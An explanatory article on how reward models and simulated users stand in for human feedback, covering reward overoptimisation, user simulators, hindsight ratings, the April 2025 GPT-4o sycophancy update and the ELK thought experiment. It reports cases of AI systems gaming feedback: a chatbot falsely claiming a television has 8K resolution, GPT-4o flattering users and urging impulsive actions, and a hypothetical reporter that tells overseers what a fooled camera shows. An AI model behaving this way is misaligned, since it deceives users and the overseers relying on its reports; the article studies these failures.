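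*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy's internal activity differed when it wrote overoptimised replies, and the paper proposes feeding this activity to the reward model so that it can adapt during training. In robotics, *CriticHack* (2026) reports a reward model for camera images whose evaluation hid its errors on the cases that optimisation amplifies.

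Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) ran the most detailed recent test in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, training policies to write stories. A judge model with 32 billion parameters stood in for the human. It had been trained on votes on Reddit stories and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The researchers used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reason before answering and others that pick the winner immediately.

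The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained on them reached a lower peak. In one case, training raised the accuracy of a reasoning judge with four billion parameters from 60% to 83%, yet a policy trained on the improved judge was eventually rated below one trained on the original. The first policy climbed to 803 points in the large judge's ratings, which use the Elo scale from chess, then fell to 501. By that time, the second policy had reached 542. On the standard Elo scale, the first policy's drop means that it would have beaten its later self about 85% of the time when it was at its peak.

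The improved judge did produce the higher peak, so a developer who knew when to stop training would still choose it. Larger judges also helped, particularly among those that answer immediately, and increasing their size kept improving the policy even when they were bigger than the policy. In another test, partly trained reasoning judges produced better policies than fully trained ones, even though the fully trained ones were more accurate.

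Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so reasoning itself may not have caused the difference in results. The ranking of the two kinds also depends on one large judge's preferences between stories, and a smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

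## Whether systems trained on simulated people work for real people

In most of these experiments, a large model did the final evaluation instead of people, so the results can't show how much real people would have liked the trained systems. A more direct test is to train one system with simulated people and another with real people or data from them, then compare the two. Few researchers have done this, because it requires paying for the human feedback that simulation is meant to replace.

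### Human and synthetic labels in robotics and Atari

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested human feedback against feedback from a synthetic oracle, which always preferred the clip with the higher score. For each of eight simulated robotics tasks, they trained one policy on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle comparisons. Human feedback ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient, so matching 700 oracle comparisons could take up to 1,400 human ones, depending on the task.

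In seven Atari games, training on 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because raters made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated their answers on a few stages of training. In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of one or two seconds were too confusing to judge.

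Human feedback worked better than the oracle's on two tasks. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk. The instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful step towards walking, so the researchers who wrote them deserve part of the credit. In the racing game Enduro, a beginner almost never overtakes another car by chance, so the score gives the oracle little basis for preferring one clip to another. Raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, and the policy learned from these intermediate steps and beat a program trained directly on the game's score. A person who understands the purpose of a task can reward useful steps that the oracle's scoring rule ignores.

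The human and oracle results can only be compared roughly, because each human result comes from a single training run, while the oracle's results are averages of five runs in robotics and three in Atari. An oracle also needs a scoring rule, and none existed for backflips. The team taught a one-legged robot to do them in under an hour, using 900 of their own comparisons.

### Walking robots trained by a crowd

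*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with far more raters. A simulated two-legged robot had to learn to stand, walk or run from 1,000 labelled pairs of clips, collected in ten rounds. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. The team trained other policies in the same way on an oracle's labels.

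A score of 1 in the table means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the task's scoring rule for the same length of time. The final scores are averages over the training after the last round of feedback.

| Task | First round, human labels | First round, synthetic labels | End, human labels | End, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
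| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

In the first round, people and the oracle judged the same clips, most of which showed aimless movement. The oracle picked a winner every time, however small the difference in score, while people often called a tie. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties made the human labels better. This is plausible, because when both robots are thrashing on the floor, picking one teaches the reward model a distinction that hardly matters.

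How often the crowd's labels matched the oracle's poorly predicted how similar the results would be. They matched on 75% of the first-round pairs for walking and only 58% for running, but the results differed least for running and most for walking. Agreement within the crowd was also a poor way to choose training pairs. For standing and walking, policies trained only on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement did worse than those trained on a random 100.

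By the end, the synthetic labels were ahead on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues think people found it harder to guide the robot once its movements were close to the target. But the raters' agreement with each other rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they weren't simply guessing.

The scoring also favours the synthetic labels, because the rule that produced them also graded the finished policies. Suppose the rule for standing gives more points the higher the robot holds its body, but people think a slight crouch is fine. A policy trained on their choices would crouch and lose points, even if every rater was happy with it. It would have been fairer to have people compare the finished robots. The human labels may really have been less precise, though, since one robot that people had trained to walk was running,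 with both feet off the ground. The first-round result is easier to trust, because the human labels scored higher even though the rule favoured the synthetic ones.

### Assistants that differ only in their simulated users

Real people judged the finished systems in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The team trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, each with a different user simulator. All the simulators came from one larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and received a summary of what a real user had wanted from a conversation. There were four:

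- The basic role-player is only told to act as a user, and writes every message itself.
- The role-player with real openings starts from a real person's message.
- The role-player with personas does too, and sometimes plays a particular kind of user, such as an impatient one.
- The fitted simulator also starts from a real message, but the team had trained it to predict what users wrote in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models.

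The simulated user and the assistant each sent up to five messages. Two other language models then scored the assistant's performance from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward.

For the test with people, the researchers recruited 283 participants online and randomly assigned each one to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and worked on it with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from that reply.

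| Assistants compared | Share of choices won by the one named first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the basic role-player, against untrained | 51% | 47–55% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against untrained | 58% | 54–62% |
| Trained with the fitted simulator, against trained with the basic role-player | 57% | 53–61% |

Training with the basic role-player made no detectable difference to people compared with the untrained assistant (the assistant as it was before this experiment). Yet in conversations with that role-player, the assistant's score from the language-model judges had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. Participants often found the assistant trained with the fitted simulator more personal and natural, though it tended to lose comparisons when they wanted something short.

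The same language models gave the rewards in every condition, so only the simulated users' messages varied between the assistants. The experiment shows that realistic messages prepare an assistant better for real users. It doesn't test whether a simulator can predict how satisfied those users will be, and simulated customers are known to rate too generously. No assistant in the study learned from human ratings, so we can't tell whether 58% is close to what training on such ratings would achieve.

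The judges may also account for some of the misleading rise in scores. When the team paired the assistant trained with the basic role-player with the fitted simulator, it still scored 12 points higher than the untrained assistant, but people had no preference between the two. People did only writing tasks, which could explain part of this difference, but the assistant may also have learned to please the judges in ways that people didn't value.

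### Real openings, personas and size

The human test couldn't separate the effect of the simulator from the effect of the opening messages, because the basic role-player wrote its own and the fitted simulator started from real ones. To separate them, Suh and colleagues tested all the assistants on WildBench, 1,024 tasks from real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply. Three language models that had played no part in the training checked each reply against a list of about 11 requirements, and the assistant that met more of them won.

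| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fitted simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Real opening messages account for 4.5 of the 13 points between the basic role-player and the fitted simulator on WildBench, so some of the fitted simulator's advantage with people may also come from its openings. But most of the WildBench gap remains when both simulators start from real messages. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator beat the one trained with the role-player and real openings 60% of the time.

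Personas added little. The assistant trained with them won 51% of direct comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone, which is within the margin of error. Demographic descriptions also did little to improve the accuracy of digital twins. Instructing a model to be impatient doesn't give it the information it lacks about real users.

A larger model didn't supply it either. Replacing the persona role-player's model with a newer one of 32 billion parameters changed its assistant's win rate only from 61.3% to 63.3%, again within the margin of error. The fitted simulator did benefit from size:

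| Size of the fitted simulator | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| 14 billion | 68.4% |
| 32 billion | 75.0% |

Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a human user, whereas a larger fitted model can learn more about what real users do. The largest fitted model also predicted users' actual words best.

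The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work. In creative writing, role playing and editing, the assistant met 10 to 13 percentage points more of the requirements with the fitted simulator than with the basic role-player. The difference was not significant in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user.

### Simulated users as test users

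Testing with 283 people is expensive, so Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. The language-model judges used in training gave scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
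| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Simulator fitted to other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

All three trained assistants look equally good when tested with the basic role-player, but when tested with the fitted simulator, the one trained with the basic role-player is almost ten points behind. In a separate comparison, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator outperformed the one trained with the role-player with real openings, and its lead grew as the conversation went on.

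The simulator in the last row learned from WildChat conversations collected in a different period, mostly with newer OpenAI models. The fitted simulator's assistant did just as well with it, which suggests that what an assistant learns from one period's users carries over to another's. But this evidence comes from simulated users and from scores given by language models.

*MIMESIS* relies on the same kind of test. Its developers at Meta first showed that an ordinary simulator can be misleading. A customer-service agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82–84% of simulated users played by leading chatbots. With purpose-built simulators, its success rate was within about ten points of the rate with real users. The team then trained agents with either Meta's simulator or GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested them with nine other simulators. Training with Meta's simulator gave better results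 with all nine and raised the average score from 26.1 to 29.5.

The same team also used the simulator to predict what the user thought of each reply. Before its next message, the simulator writes the simulated user's private thoughts, and a coaching model turns these into notes on how the agent could have done better. Training on the notes raised the average to 31.1. This uses more of the predicted feedback than a single score does, but the agent is learning from invented thoughts that nobody can check against a real user's.

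All nine test users were simulated, and five were general-purpose chatbots, the kind the team had just found too easy to satisfy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for AI agents, warns that such improvements may show only that the agent suits its evaluator. Suh and colleagues' results are more reassuring, because the assistant trained with the fitted simulator ranked first with both people and other simulators. But that is one study, and its human test covered only two of the trained assistants.

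### Behaviour that simulators leave out

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, investigated what the simulated conversations lack. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and gave 24 simulators the same goals as the real users. A language model described how each user behaved, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The team grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one:

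$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

$P$ is the share of real users in each cluster, $Q$ is the share of simulated users, and $M$ is the average of the two. The result is zero if every kind of behaviour is equally common in both groups.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
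| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |

On coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro successfully imitated users who ask for alternatives, reject a solution or point out an error. It failed to imitate users who write tersely and give orders, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that are rare among real users. An assistant trained with it would get little practice with terse requests such as "shorter".

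Larger models were not reliably closer to real users, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than a 70-billion-parameter version. Mixing simulators with different faults helped a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226. UserLM-8B did best on writing, but it was trained on WildChat, so its training data may have included some of the test conversations.

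Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to OpenAI's models, many of them old, while the simulated users talked to a recent Qwen model. People might be less terse with a better assistant.

Real users can also lose interest and leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped each conversation at up to three points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. The simulated messages matched those of eventual buyers well. For customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was weighing up the purchase in 21.9% of the real messages and 40.1% of the simulated ones.

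Telling the simulator that it could be bored or impatient cut the average error to a fifth. But the gap between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed, because the simulator now made buyers too reluctant. Chen takes this as evidence that better instructions can't solve the problem. However, even a perfect predictor would leave such a gap if it saw only the conversation so far. Suppose half of the customers with identical conversations are about to leave. The best a simulator can do is make half of its customers leave, and its customers will then seem too keen compared with the real ones who left and too reluctant compared with those who stayed. The average error is better evidence, and it shows that the simulated customers were clearly too interested without the extra instruction.

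After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered buying, compared with 45% of real ones. A sales agent trained on the simulated customers would probably learn to pitch too often, though Chen did not train one.

### What the human data contributes

Fitting a simulator to human data doesn't always make it more realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, four models trained for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for likeness to real customers, compared with 76.0 for the best prompted model. HumanLM-opinion scored lowest of the four, although it was among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' coding test. Simulated customers have to follow detailed instructions about a booking or an order, and open-ended chats contain few examples of this, so the human data needs to come from conversations similar to the ones being simulated.

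An assistant can also learn from such data without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained one to write the next reply in stored WildChat conversations, using the same language models as judges. On WildBench, it tied with the assistant trained with the fitted simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons, and beat all the assistants trained with role-players. WildBench also tests single replies to stored conversations, which suits this method. In full conversations with simulated users, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored about one to two points higher. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on what real people wrote. With the simulator, an assistant can also learn from the consequences of a reply, such as a clarifying question that helps two turns later.

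The fitted simulator's success supports the case for prediction, because it produced an assistant that people preferred without anyone being consulted during training. But the simulator depended on messages that people had already written in 269,000 conversations. Those messages were cheap because people wrote them for their own purposes, so nobody had to pay raters. However, they record what users typed to older assistants, not how users would rate or answer a new one.

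That limits how long a fitted simulator stays useful. As training changes the assistant, its replies can lead conversations into situations that the simulator's data doesn't cover, and the assistant may learn to exploit the unrealistic messages that follow. A reward model fitted only to early clips caused similar trouble in Pong. Suh and colleagues suggest releasing the improved assistant from time to time, collecting new conversations with real users and refitting the simulator, which brings back some of the data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.

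They also suggest starting from the middle of a real conversation and simulating only the next turn or two, which gives the simulator less opportunity to drift from human behaviour. But an assistant trained only one or two turns ahead may never learn that a clarifying question is worth asking.

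## Whether immediate ratings match what people conclude later

Training on whole conversations still leaves out what happens afterward. A tenant who asks for a letter to the landlord learns how good it was only when the landlord reacts, perhaps a week later. A rater who scores the letter at once has to guess that reaction. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people routinely judge unfinished work by imagining how it will turn out. A feedback predictor that matched the rater perfectly would reproduce any mistake in that guess.

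If $\hat{R}$ is the predicted rating, $R_{\text{now}}$ the rating a person gives at once and $R_{\text{later}}$ the one they would give after seeing the result, then

$$R_{\text{later}} - \hat{R} = (R_{\text{later}} - R_{\text{now}}) + (R_{\text{now}} - \hat{R})$$

Better reward models and more comparisons reduce only the second bracket. The first bracket harms training when some replies look better than they turn out to be. It would be harmless if it were the same for every reply, because training depends on differences between scores.

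Suppose raters expect a firm letter to get the boiler repaired 80% of the time and a polite one 50% of the time, but the real rates are 40% for firm letters and 60% for polite ones. Raters will prefer the firm letter, and a perfect predictor of their choices will rank it higher. For every 1,000 tenants who send the firm letter instead of the polite one, 200 more boilers stay broken. This problem arises even when the AI system doesn't change anybody's preferences, since the tenants want their boilers repaired throughout.

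### How well people predict their own reactions

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe a common error in these forecasts, the impact bias, in which people overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. One cause is that people focus on the event and forget what else will be going on. Football fans who imagine their team winning a big game picture the game and leave out next week's deadlines at work. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) report six studies of events such as a break-up, an election defeat and a failure to get tenure, and found that people overestimate how long bad news will upset them.

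The details a chatbot emphasizes could distort ratings of its advice. If its reply about a new car focuses on acceleration, a rater will probably imagine driving fast and forget about parking, insurance and traffic. A duller reply that mentions insurance may lead to a better purchase but get a lower score.

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested whether people predict their own reaction to an event better from a description of it or from somebody else's reaction to it. In one experiment, female students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some first saw the man's photograph and a short profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Among the 25 students compared, those who saw only the other woman's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately.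 A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, gave the same result. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) puts the improvement at 30 to 60%. Yet the students believed a description would have helped them more.

The samples are small, and speed dating is very different from using a chatbot, but the result suggests that developers could use ratings from people who have already followed a piece of advice to predict what the next user will think of it. That prediction might be more accurate than the user's own prediction.

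Immediate ratings may be less biased than these studies imply, because each rating concerns one particular reply. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people forecast their feelings about a particular event more accurately than their feelings in general, and researchers have often asked about the latter. Missing facts may be a bigger problem for raters than misjudged feelings.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late ratings of real chatbot conversations. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations about subjects such as homework, shopping and travel, and to rate a conversation again when they opened an email that seemed related to it. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

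| Quality rated | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

Most of the changes on every quality were for the worse. But only the change in trust was statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.045, and five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. Being asked twice may also have made people more critical. One participant said the repeated questions made them notice how often the chatbot simply agreed.

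The interviews are more informative than the averages. One participant confidently emailed colleagues a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Even the most careful rater would have missed this in the first rating without checking another source.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots on feedback that raters gave after seeing an outcome. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They built three advice settings, in which a chatbot helps a user choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each user has a requirement and three options to choose from, and only the chatbot can see all the details. In one case, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture:

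| Television | Price | 8K resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | Yes |

The researchers score the customer's decision separately from the customer's satisfaction. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price that meets the requirement}}{\text{price paid}}$$

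Television C therefore scores 1 and television A scores 0.77.

The language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and supplied the training data by comparing pairs of conversations. In the ordinary version, it gave this feedback immediately after making its choice, while in the hindsight version it first found out whether the purchase met the requirement. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that television B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended C.

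Across the shopping tests, one small chatbot trained on immediate feedback earned an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' decisions scored −0.71, so they would have done better to buy nothing. When the chatbot was trained on hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and the decisions scored 0.18. In the restaurant and course settings, training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but made decisions worse, while training on hindsight feedback improved decisions.

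The simulated customer's preferences don't seem to have caused the problem. Liang and colleagues showed ten of the training scenarios to people, 30 per scenario, and the simulated customer's choice of shop matched the majority's in all ten. Ten scenarios are too few to show that it always would, but training went wrong even though the simulated customer seemed to be a good rater.

The researchers then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped for an item that had to meet an assigned requirement, decided whether to buy, and then rated the chatbot. Buyers next learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep or return the item.

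| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Second rating (1–5) | Decision score | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A perfect predictor of people's first ratings would have scored the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. After people learned the outcome, they rated the two more than a point apart. The hindsight chatbot's first rating was only slightly lower, so in this test honest advice did not make people noticeably less satisfied at the time.

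The experiment was well suited to finding a gap between immediate ratings and later conclusions. The outcome was a fact the chatbot had access to from the start, so hindsight mainly exposed false claims, which a developer could have caught by checking the chatbot's statements against the product list. Participants did not spend their own money or use a television for a year. It is also much harder to determine whether a course was worth taking than whether a screen has 8K resolution.

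Still, the benefits of hindsight feedback extended beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, a chatbot's score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after it trained with hindsight feedback on shopping conversations alone. After the same training with immediate feedback, its score was 0.43.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Waiting for real outcomes would slow training down, and letting people suffer bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore have a language model simulate the outcome, and argue that this helps even if the simulation is inaccurate. Their reasoning rests on where the rater's information comes from:

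$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as whether television B has 8K resolution, and $U$ is how well things turn out for the customer. The customer's belief $b$ comes partly from the chatbot, which can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ by making the customer too optimistic. If developers keep the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, the chatbot can't influence the simulator's belief $P$, so lying about television B has no effect on the simulated picture quality.

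The argument holds if the simulator's errors are random. Suppose television B lacks 8K resolution and the simulator gets the resolution of any television wrong one time in five, whatever the chatbot has said. If a satisfied customer gives +1 and a disappointed one gives −1, recommending C gets an average rating of $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, and lying about B gets −0.6. Honest advice gets the higher average rating as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time.

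Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own seven-billion-parameter model. The decision score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback. But this simulator only had to determine whether a product met a stated requirement, so the test shows little about outcomes that are hard to predict.

Errors that favour one kind of advice are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator makes the same mistake about letters as the raters, and simulates landlords responding to 80% of firm letters and 50% of polite ones. The chatbot will then learn to write firm letters, just as it would from immediate ratings. A fixed simulator can be overoptimised in the same way as a fixed reward model because the chatbot's advice determines which outcome gets simulated, even though the chatbot cannot improve that outcome just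 by sounding persuasive.

Keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt is also harder for tasks other than shopping. A landlord's response to a tenant's letter depends on the wording, so the prompt has to include the letter the chatbot wrote. If the letter sounds more persuasive than it is, it could mislead the tenant and also lead the simulator to predict too favorable a response from the landlord.

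The paper also proves a result about how far ahead the rater needs to look. If each later step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards range from $\underline{r}$ to $\bar{r}$, then stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference in value between two policies by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r}-\underline{r})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the error from stopping early is at most about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. These limits assume that the outcomes up to that point are correct. A simulator that predicts 50 steps ahead has more chances to make errors, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

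Developers can check a simulator by following up with a random sample of real users. If 60% of polite letters succeed and the simulator predicts 50%, following up with a few hundred tenants would be enough to reveal the difference. Developers would have to repeat the check as the chatbot's advice changed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the limits of immediate feedback when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. By 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

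OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the model had become too flattering and agreeable because the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

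Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

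The thumbs ratings and the A/B tests were both real human feedback, and the people in the A/B tests judged the new model's own replies, as advocates of asking people throughout training recommend. This fresh feedback did not help because it recorded whether people liked the model during a short trial, which did not predict the judgement that followed wider use, when the flattery had become obvious. The testers' unease was closer to that later judgement than the much larger amount of data from users.

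It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no figures. OpenAI also didn't show that the people who first liked the model later came to dislike it, so some complaints may have come from users who would have disliked it immediately. After the withdrawal, the company said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and would block a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good.

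*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs-up more often than average.

The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. For example, some users had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Where Claude had distorted users' actions or value judgements, thumbs-up ratings were well below average. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by expressions of regret. But when users had adopted a false belief, their ratings were still above average. Those users apparently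 hadn't discovered the mistake, so asking them later would not necessarily have produced lower ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, reproduced users' apparent preference for disempowering ones. Claude wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and the team selected those that the reward model scored highest. This selection didn't change the share of disempowering replies much, so the reward model neither reproduced the preference nor corrected for it.

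### Predicting a belief and reporting the truth

A person who never discovers a mistake will give the same wrong rating now and later. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an extreme version of this problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A prediction model forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the forecast looks good. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond while tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place.

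To forecast that picture correctly, the prediction model must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that uses the prediction model's internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator honestly reports what the prediction model represents about the vault. A human simulator reports what it predicts a person who saw the camera picture would believe.

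| What happens | Camera picture | Person's belief | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond in place | Still there | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | Gone | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | Diamond in place | Still there | "No" | "Yes" |

Only the first two cases can go into the training data, because people know the right answers to them. Anyone who labelled the third from the picture would label it wrongly. The two reporters therefore agree on every case that people can check, so training gives both the same loss, however many of these cases it includes. If a few faked pictures got into the data with the label "yes", the human simulator would fit the data better than the honest reporter.

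A feedback predictor does the same thing as the human simulator by design, because its developers reward it for giving the answer a person would give. It can match every human judgement in a test and still predict approval of the theft. Predicting approval "considered at length" would not solve this if the imagined person could see only the camera picture.

More cameras would expose some thefts, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that a capable enough system could find plans that fool every camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses the main ideas among 197 proposed solutions. One is to reward a reporter for giving different answers when the vault differs but the picture is the same. A human simulator could pass this test by using the prediction model's internal information as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider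 possible. Its answers would then vary without being any more truthful.

The organisation looks for methods that work even in the worst case, so one plausible counterexample counts against a proposal. The thought experiment shows that a reporter's agreement with people on cases they can check is not enough to tell whether it is a human simulator. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one, and Christiano and his co-authors say it isn't obvious which reporter would result.

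Seeing the outcome helps when it lets people check something they could not check before. In the shopping experiment, customers could not see the television's details at first, but the researchers later told them whether it met the requirement. The owner of the vault might discover the theft by opening the door or trying to sell the diamond. If the owner only ever looks at the camera picture, the rating will still be mistaken however long they wait.
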